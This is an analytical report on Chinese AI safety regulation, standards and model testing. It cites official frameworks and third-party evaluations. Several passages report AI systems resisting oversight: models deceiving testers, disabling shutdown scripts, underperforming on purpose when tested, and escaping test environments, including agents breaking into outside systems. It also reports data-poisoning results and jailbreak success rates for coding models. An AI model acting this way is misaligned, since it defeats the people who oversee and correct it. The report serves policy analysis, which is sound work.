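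The penalties in the Interim Measures come mostly from other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies use technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking access.

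For a company that depends on income from a public chatbot, suspension could cost more than a fine. But CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, such as its limits on personal and copyrighted training data, when Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The security minister's six risks

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made his September 2026 call for an AI risk control system in an essay in the CAC's own magazine. He named six risks. The Chinese text in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives them in this order:

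1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by using foreign AI products.
4. Some countries use export controls and closed technology to hold back others.
5. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automated decisions disrupt social governance, and the law can't keep up.
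6. AI changes the nature of warfare.

Chen called the first risk a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", in China Daily's translation. *Institutional security* here means the security of the political system, so the minister was talking about the survival of party rule. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also identified the threat to the regime and noted that Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the time.

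The second risk overlaps with what AI researchers elsewhere fear. Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which attack and defence become fully automatic, and warned of serious danger to critical infrastructure. The six risks do not include loss of control or biological weapons.

Chen's ministry works on political security and counter-espionage, so these priorities are what one would expect from him, and the list shouldn't be read as the leadership's ranking of AI dangers. Xi Jinping had a different emphasis in July. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must always remain under human control. Still, Chen's essay shows that a senior official can discuss AI risk at length in the main AI regulator's magazine and put the party's security first.

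Chen did not want to slow AI down. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". "Baseline requirement" is weaker than the IAEA's "overriding priority", although a strictly enforced baseline could still stop a dangerous project.

He also proposed a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. China Daily reported that he wanted faster progress on laws covering research and development as well as use. Such laws could cover the training and internal use that the Interim Measures leave out. They might address loss of control, or only espionage and political threats, depending on who drafted them.

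### Fraud, privacy and children

Of the 31 risks, 23 concern discrimination, business conduct, individual rights or accuracy, which many democracies also regulate, so it would be unfair to call all this censorship. Only three are political on their face: subversion, damage to national security or the national image, and separatism or disunity. But officials can also use vaguer items, such as "false and harmful information", against political speech.

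Several of the rules give people useful protection. Under GB/T 45654-2025, developers need consent before they train on personal information. Users must be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training, and if they do this through a menu, it should take no more than four clicks. Services suitable for children must let guardians set limits, such as how long a child can spend on them. Labels on generated images and video can make fraud harder. When a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must act against the user and tell the authorities.

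The CAC and four other agencies went further in April 2026 with a regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July. AI Safety in China reports that it bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. These rules seem intended to protect children rather than the party.

In the same regulation, the agencies also gave way to practical or commercial concerns. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final version requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The data annotation standard that accompanies GB/T 45654-2025 changed in a similar way. Concordia AI found that the final version of that standard cut the required share of safety-related annotations from 30% to 3%,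 though it also added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk.

These protections weaken the case that Chinese regulators care only about political control. They provide much less evidence about frontier risk, because a state can protect children from manipulative chatbots without testing a model for help with a pathogen. TC260 could add biological weapons to the question banks by revising a standard, but an average over 1,000 answers would still be the wrong test. The CAC would also need specialists who could judge whether a dangerous answer would work.

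## Loss of control in national standards and state policy

The tests that a chatbot must pass before its launch in China do not cover loss of control. TC260 addresses it in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The framework is voluntary, but TC260 drafts standards to implement it, and party leaders use some of the same language.

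SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives the first edition in English. TC260 issued that edition to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. It hoped to build consensus among governments, companies and international organisations, so it was writing partly for foreigners from the start. The CAC has guided all three editions. CNCERT organised the work on the 2025 edition, according to Geopolitechs. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre among the drafters of the 2026 edition.

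### Three editions on the same five points

| Point | 2024 (1.0) | 2025 (2.0) | 2026 (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Some current models already deceive testers and resist shutdown; AI shows signs of improving itself |
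| Weapons and cyberattack | AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and automate cyberattacks | The same dangers, with more specific examples | A separate section on cyberattack includes attacks that an AI agent starts by itself |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Misuse of open models is a listed risk | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
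| Risk grading | A proposal to grade systems and register the most powerful | Principles for grading | Grading by use, level of intelligence and scale, with an appendix |
| Developers' duties | General advice | Over 30 measures for developers and others, from research to everyday use | Guidelines for the same stages; officials add outside checks on companies' own assessments |

TC260's 2024 framework listed loss of control last among its ethical risks. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. Even this short passage was unusual in an official Chinese document. Concordia AI judged at the time, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, that the framework gave frontier risks "substantial treatment".

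The 2025 edition added a possible leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future danger. It still lists escape from human control among the indirect effects of AI on society, but it also describes a version of it among the flaws of today's models. According to the framework, a model may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers or hide what it can do in order to finish a task. It gives examples of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and models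 that broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 takes these examples from industry reports and names neither the models nor their developers. By then there had been an American case in July, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and a Chinese one in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The drafters evidently follow international research closely. But they could have compiled the list by reading foreign publications, so it's weak evidence that Chinese agencies have tested for these behaviours themselves.

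The preface warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn to optimise themselves and recursively improve. It calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether AI's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, but proposes no limit on using AI to develop better AI. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the same warning but goes further, concluding that the United States and China should slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

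The 2026 edition covers cyberattack as a risk of both misuse and loss of control. Attackers can now give orders in ordinary language and need much less skill, while defences that rely on fixed rules may fail. An agent with a legitimate task may also decide on its own to complete it through an attack. TC260 says that in the worst case this could cause widespread incidents without warning.

Official attention to biological and chemical weapons is more scattered. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 flagged the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but the newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the white paper left out AI's other weapons risks and its use in cyberattacks. The newsletter reported in a headline on 10 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology as well as loss of control.

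The 2026 edition is fairly candid about the risks of open-weight models, considering how much Chinese companies have invested in them. It says that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that nobody can update every copy at once. The same paragraph criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit safety mechanisms that the developer designs alone. Both criticisms are reasonable, though the second also suits Chinese developers who compete with closed American products.

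The new edition also prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open models, according to an interviewer on state television, in a transcript carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Stricter treatment may follow. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce different rules for different tiers of model. Concordia AI reports that two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed something similar. They think open models need no urgent regulation yet, but they want a permanent centre to assess them by capability and how far they have spread, because a jump in capability could quickly make regulation urgent.

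TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. That works well for a hospital chatbot but less well for an unreleased frontier model, which could be extremely capable but used by only a few hundred engineers. Such a model's grade would depend on how much weight TC260 gives intelligence. In 2024 TC260 had suggested registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold, which would have covered such a model, but it did not specify a number. The CAC's filing rules still depend on a service's influence on the public.

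The developers' guidelines have become more practical. SESEC found that the 2025 edition kept the structure of the first and added detail throughout. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) described it as a move from a static list of risks to managing a system throughout its life. Geopolitechs gives examples, such as being able to return to an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities and keeping logs.

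Officials have also publicly acknowledged gaps in testing. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC data centre that helped draft the new edition, said in a state broadcaster's report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. An official from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, but if Wang is right, the third parties don't yet have all the tests they need.

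### Innovation first

The 2026 edition's statement of principles names promoting innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same sentence, preventing and defusing safety risks as the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). That sentence also calls for research into consensus norms on catastrophic AI risk. TC260 used the same formula about innovation and risk in 2024. Its warnings about loss of control have become much more serious since then, but its order of priorities has not changed.

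If a developer discovered a week before launch that its model deceives testers, this sentence would not help it decide whether to delay. The next paragraph helps a little. In it, TC260 says regulators should tolerate mistakes in controlled trials but act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival. TC260 therefore seems to want leniency for ordinary problems and firmness for the worst ones, but neither principle establishes who decides whether a deceptive model is among the worst.

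CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable by the state. On that view, there is no contradiction in China developing the technology quickly and managing the dangers as they appear. But TC260 itself suggests that AI may come to develop faster than people can foresee, in which case this approach might not work.

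The list of risks also includes a complaint that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This appears in the same section as stolen model weights and tampered chips, and TC260 made much the same complaint in 2024. Including it makes sense if *anquan* covers protecting China's AI industry from hostile governments. But a shortage of chips does not make a model more likely to deceive its testers. It could even slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so a policy that reduces this "safety risk" might increase others on the list.

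For the same reason, the framework's length is a poor measure of Beijing's concern about frontier risk. Some of the text is about what other countries might do to Chinese AI, rather than what AI might do to people. The English half of the 2026 edition gave that complaint a foreign audience. TC260 publishes the framework during the national cybersecurity week every year, so the edition's release on 14 September, shortly before talks between China and the United States, is little evidence that it was timed for them.

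Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the 2026 edition was "not mandatory" but served as a benchmark. Wen added that regulators may follow it when overseeing AI products, according to the translation in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### From framework to standard

To turn a warning in the framework into standards, TC260 lists the standards it will need and a working group drafts them. Officials can then check companies against those standards. The framework was changing faster than TC260 could complete this process. TC260 published a list in January 2025 to implement the first framework, but had not updated it for the second when Concordia AI checked in spring 2026. The third framework came out that September.

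WG9, TC260's new working group on AI safety, is supposed to speed this up. Previously, a group that also covered quantum computing did most of the work. Zhou Bowen, the chair, comes from a laboratory that studies frontier risks, while the vice-chairs from the police institute and the state evaluation centre are likely to be more interested in crime, hacking and espionage. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

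Four days later TC260 published six priorities for the year, and they were less ambitious than Zhou's speech:

- grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions
- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails, which are filters and other limits on what a model does
- protection of data and personal information

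None of these mentions loss of control or weapons by name. The work on agents and guardrails comes closest, since a guardrail standard could require a model to refuse to help with a pathogen, and an agent standard could require a reliable way to stop the agent.

A 90-page TC260 report on agents gives a clearer idea of the drafters' priorities. According to AI Safety in China, it identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. The first will probably be a general security framework for agents, and others will cover testing and agents that work together. Most of the report concerns practical failures such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and errors that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI takes this as a sign of some concern about human control, though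 the same measures would also help with ordinary errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

The group met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, with more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations. They discussed 16 proposed national standards, as Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports. Concordia AI has joined WG9 too, so it has good access for its reports on the group but also some interest in the group's success.

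No finished national standard with a test or threshold for weapons misuse or loss of control was public by early December 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this. TC260 published its technical document on generative AI in February 2024, and the national standard that replaced it took effect 21 months later. At that pace, a proposal discussed in May 2026 would take effect in early 2028. TC260's list of priorities is better evidence than the delay, because TC260 could have included dangerous capabilities and did not.

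### Rules for agents and the unwritten AI law

AI agents became a political concern in early 2026, when one called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China and several agencies warned about its security. In May the CAC and other bodies jointly issued guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, according to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

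"Loss of control" here seems to refer to an agent that its operator can't stop or correct during a task. That is much narrower than an AI that competes with humanity for power, but the remedies overlap, because engineers who can't interrupt an agent that is booking flights are unlikely to be able to interrupt one that is copying itself to other servers.

Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This would be easy when an agent asks before making a payment, but much harder when it takes thousands of small steps an hour, because a user who had to approve each one would soon approve them without reading. Guidelines normally carry no penalties of their own, although Reuters writes that these "require" developers to improve.

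An AI law could create binding duties, and some Chinese scholars want it to cover extreme risks. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, has published an outline of the fourth version of its model law. Concordia AI reports that the model law would require developers to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. These duties would also apply to AI agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want standards for frontier safety, emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks.

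A third group, at Nanjing University, has written a draft that is only 13 pages long and would leave most details to later regulations. It would ban some AI uses outright, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and would also limit how the state itself uses AI.

None of these texts is a government bill, and it is unclear whether the government will adopt any of them. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single AI law because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Xi and the state security minister have since called for legislation, and in August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader law. Legislation looks more likely than it did in April, although the research could continue for years.

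### What the leaders have said about human control

The party's leaders have spoken about AI safety several times since the Third Plenum of July 2024 called for systems to oversee it. On 28 February 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held a study session on building a safer China. According to AI Safety in China, Xi treated AI safety as part of national security, and the session placed AI risks under "public security" alongside disaster prevention and workplace safety. As at the Third Plenum, leaders compared AI risks to accidents and emergencies, not only to enemies of the state.

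The Politburo devoted another study session to AI itself that April. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He also told the same officials to make China self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software.

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that AI must "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, which are two of the three classes of AI risk that TC260 had set out in September 2025. In September 2026 TC260 in turn put his words about human control into the 2026 framework, in a paragraph that also repeats his April 2025 list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

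Shared phrases like these are poor evidence of shared conviction. Chinese officials are expected to repeat the leader's formulas whether or not they have thought about them, so the speech and the framework shouldn't count as two independent signs of concern. But an engineer or official who wants money for research on controlling AI can now quote Xi in support.

Xi also had good diplomatic reasons to sound responsible at the conference. 29 countries signed up there as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, and he had promises to announce to developing countries. The Politburo sessions are somewhat better evidence of what the leadership wants from its own officials, although state media published summaries of those too.

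"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. It could mean that engineers can always switch a model off, that users make the final decisions, or that the party makes them. The party would consider a model out of control if it exposed official corruption against its operators' wishes, though this might benefit the public. All three readings would still rule out an AI that escapes onto the internet and resists everyone.

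The leaders' statements also leave it unclear how urgent the problem is. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Low near-term probability is a weak reason for low priority if the harm would be enormous and the safeguards take years to build. The ranking also predates the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

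### Export controls and the definition of a frontier model

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. It adds 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, exports would be prohibited for 14 and restricted for 26. The ministries want to ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems.

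The draft defines frontier models by computing power and size, and the ministries use that definition to decide which technology needs an export licence. A company could run a frontier model inside China without one, however dangerous the model was. A safety regulator could instead use such a definition to decide which models need testing before release, much as TC260 suggested in 2024.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) likewise reports that the controls distinguish between transferring a technology and providing access to it.

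The distinction makes sense for trade, because a foreign customer who only sends questions to a server in China can't easily copy the model. It also has some value for safety, because a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. But the ministries would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and they plan simpler licensing for open-source exports. The models that developers are least able to correct would therefore face some of the lightest controls. AI Safety in China described the effect in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

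Officials say the draft is meant to protect national security and core technologies, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. The commerce ministry also told reporters that it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The list also covers solar panel technology, so its main purpose is to keep China's industrial advantages, though the concern about misuse may be sincere.

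By early December 2026 the ministries had not announced a final list. A separate rule that took effect the day the draft appeared already requires companies to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). The ministries proposed their own controls 32 days after TC260 listed other countries' export controls as a risk to AI safety.

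## Who tests Chinese models and what follows from a bad result

Several Chinese organisations test AI models for dangers that the CAC's filing tests leave out, such as help with cyberattacks and resistance to being shut down. They include CAICT, two research institutes in Shanghai and Beijing, and Concordia AI. Their tests have become much more ambitious since 2025, and some of the results are bad. None of these organisations can keep a model off the market.

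A test can be independent in some ways and not in others. A developer that chooses the questions can avoid those its model would fail. A tester who can only send questions to a finished product will learn less than one who can examine the weights. It also matters who controls publication and whether the tester can stop a release.

| Tester | Who chooses the test | What it examines | What it publishes |
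|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | CAICT, with industry input through the AIIA | Open-weight models, and products that companies enter voluntarily | Certificates, and results mostly without model names |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory | Recent frontier models | Technical reports |
| Beijing-AISI | The institute | More than 20 leading models | A benchmark and general findings |
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Concordia AI | Models from 15 developers | Regular reports with risk scores |
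| Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | One model and its main rivals | A report that names them all |

In every row, the developer decides whether to release the model. The CAC can block a public chatbot's launch, but its filing tests mostly concern content. CnAISDA does not test models. According to the newsletter ChinAI's March 2026 summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

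### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies for it through the AIIA. The first version was broad and even tested models for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI. The published results then became narrower, and the May 2025 update covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. All fifteen models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but later corrected himself because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

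On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, its biggest revision so far. Earlier versions covered content, resistance to attack and application safety. According to Concordia AI, CAICT added a frontier-safety dimension covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for AI agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance.

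The first results of 2026 concerned agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The contrast isn't surprising, because Chinese developers have had to train their models to avoid forbidden content for years. Refusing a harmful task is also harder than avoiding harmful content, since each step of the task may look innocent.

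In March 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The round included coding models, AI smartphones, agents and platforms for developing large models. Concordia AI noted that the categories for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks. The new dimension shows that CAICT considers deception and loss of control worth testing, but it is much weaker evidence than a completed test.

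Because enrolment is voluntary, a company that expects to fail can stay away, and the public can't distinguish it from one that never considered applying. Even if every participant earned a certificate, we would learn little about other developers' models. CAICT also needs companies to keep coming back, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most informative published test covered 15 open-weight coding models in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium and two high.

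The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They asked the models to write programs from a description, to rewrite existing programs and to explain code in words. AI Safety in China gives the main results:

- When people without expertise asked for attack code, they got a working program in 32.7% of attempts.
- In 9.5% of cases the program could have done real harm without any changes.
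- The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced techniques to get past their safeguards.
- They resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time.

CAICT, a state tester, published a warning that models from three of China's best-known developers could enable autonomous cyberattacks on a wide scale. This shows that Chinese institutions can release bad news about Chinese AI.

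But CAICT did not say which models received which rating, so a company that wanted to build a product on one of the 15 could not tell whether it had picked one of the two high-risk models. At least five of Alibaba's nine models in the test must have been medium or high risk, because only four of the 15 scored better than medium. Readers can't tell from the totals who made the two high-risk models.

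ChinAI found that CAICT withholds model names from most of its results. CAICT's November 2025 safety report mentions a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, but doesn't name it, so readers can't warn its users. The figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both 200% increases.

CAICT does sometimes name a model. It tested DeepSeek's R1 jointly with the financial technology company Ant Group and found that 6% of the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, touched on sensitive categories. The report calls this a "new type of content security risk". One joint test is far too little evidence to conclude that CAICT names models over political content but withholds their names over cyberattack.

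By contrast, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, named Zhipu's GLM-5.2 when it published an assessment of the model. It found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI had written. Questions from public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, which a new private benchmark avoids. However, GLM-5.2 comes from a foreign competitor, so naming it did not hurt any American company. A fairer comparison with CAICT would be whether CAISI names American models that do badly.

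### Why CAICT ranks loss of control medium-low

In a report of 24 November 2025, CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Risks that are severe, likely and present in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank medium, because they are likely but less severe. Self-awareness and loss of control in a future human-level AI rank "medium-low" despite the very severe harm they could cause, because they seem unlikely to happen soon and the technology is immature. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

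Counting technological maturity separately biases the ranking further towards present problems. An immature technology is already less likely to cause harm soon, so a danger from future AI loses points twice for much the same reason. Eleven weeks later, CAICT added loss of control to version 2.0 of the benchmark, which was a better step than the ranking and a reasonable way to begin the monitoring it had recommended.

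The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. AI Safety in China found the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. The new benchmark includes "misuse in dangerous domains", which may fill the gap. CAICT also wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

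### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory studies the risks that CAICT ranked lower. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework defines *red lines*, which are outcomes that no developer should accept, and *yellow lines*, which are early warnings that a model is approaching a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

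A second version of the framework followed in 2026. Its red lines concern cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory has also tested models against these lines. Its first technical report covered seven areas, including self-replication and collusion among AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or for uncontrolled AI research, in which an AI improves AI systems without proper human oversight. Some models reached the yellow zone in other areas, such as persuasion.

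The project's website, AI45Lab, describes version 1.5 of the technical report as an incremental update. By then the laboratory had added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, its test of hacking ability, and examined agents in online communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Recent reasoning models were significantly better than their predecessors at persuading people. In another experiment, corrupting only 1% to 5% of models' data made them dishonest in unrelated areas. The laboratory also studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

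These are serious tests of frontier risk, and some concern behaviour with no obvious connection to political content. But their reassuring results can go out of date within months. In the original PACEbench experiment in late 2025, seven frontier models could exploit some individual vulnerabilities but did much worse against networks of several machines. None got past real defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By August 2026, Zhipu was delaying the release of a model because it was so good at hacking.

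### Applying the lines to open-weight models

The Shanghai framework assumes that a developer can still control its model after release, for example by checking who its customers are or filtering what they ask. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Zhipu published a companion document for such models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers should test the most harmful version that someone else could make from it.

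They judge the danger by four things: what the model makes possible, who might use it, where they would run it and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a model that can help plan work with a pathogen is less dangerous if all DNA suppliers screen their orders. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is sensible because the factors affect one another so much, but two teams could put the same model in different zones. The team that decides usually works for the developer, which has a commercial reason to prefer the green zone.

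In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, perhaps by offering the model through its own servers while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall the weights, so the response has to come from potential victims and the companies that host copies.

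In the document, the amount of testing also depends on how much danger a model adds to what is already available. Models that exceed the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while those well below it need only light checks. The best Chinese open-weight models are usually some months behind the closed American ones, so many of them would qualify for less testing than the leaders. This makes sense for each release on its own, but as the frontier advances, a model that would have needed an audit one year may need only light checks the next, although it is just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases and advise developers to review their thresholds.

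### Beijing-AISI

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) takes a broader approach. Its head is Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has long warned about existential risk. The institute's benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk, spanning ordinary safety problems, eight industries, robots, scientific uses of AI, effects on society, and catastrophic and existential risks. The institute has used it to test more than 20 leading models with tens of thousands of items. It found widespread weaknesses, notably in risky autonomous behaviour by agents, in scientific uses and in the catastrophic category.

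Beijing-AISI also publishes practical tools, including one for checking the security of the agent OpenClaw, which it released as the agent spread in early 2026. The institute has no power over developers, although its name suggests a national body like Britain's AI Security Institute. A benchmark with 94 categories can cover each one only in limited depth, so it is most useful for identifying models that need longer tests by specialists.

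### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier AI risks. The platform started in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It tests Chinese and foreign models the same way, which makes it more useful for comparing them than tests that developers design for their own products.

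For each area, the platform calculates a risk index from benchmarks of dangerous capability, such as knowledge of how to exploit software, and benchmarks of safety, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. The index rises with capability and falls with safety, so a very capable model that refuses reliably can score the same as a weaker model that complies with harmful requests. The index suits a closed model, whose developer can maintain the safeguards. It is less informative about an open-weight model, because a user can remove the safeguards and keep the capability.

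In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One possible reason is that misuse usually begins with a harmful request, which developers know how to train a model to refuse. Deception or resistance to shutdown can arise during a legitimate task, when there is no such request. Commercial incentives may also contribute, since a model that helps a criminal can embarrass its developer immediately.

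Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Nobody knows how benchmark scores translate into real attacks, so a tripled index does not mean that a catastrophe is three times as likely. Still, a Chinese organisation announced a sharp increase in frontier risk less than a month after taking a visible part in the country's largest AI event.

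### DeepSeek commissions a test

In November 2026 Concordia AI published a much more detailed test of a single model, which DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its predecessor from April and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

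DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology benchmarks it beat baselines set by experts or other people, and it might help with laboratory problems or with interpreting DNA sequences. It had considerable knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest model there.

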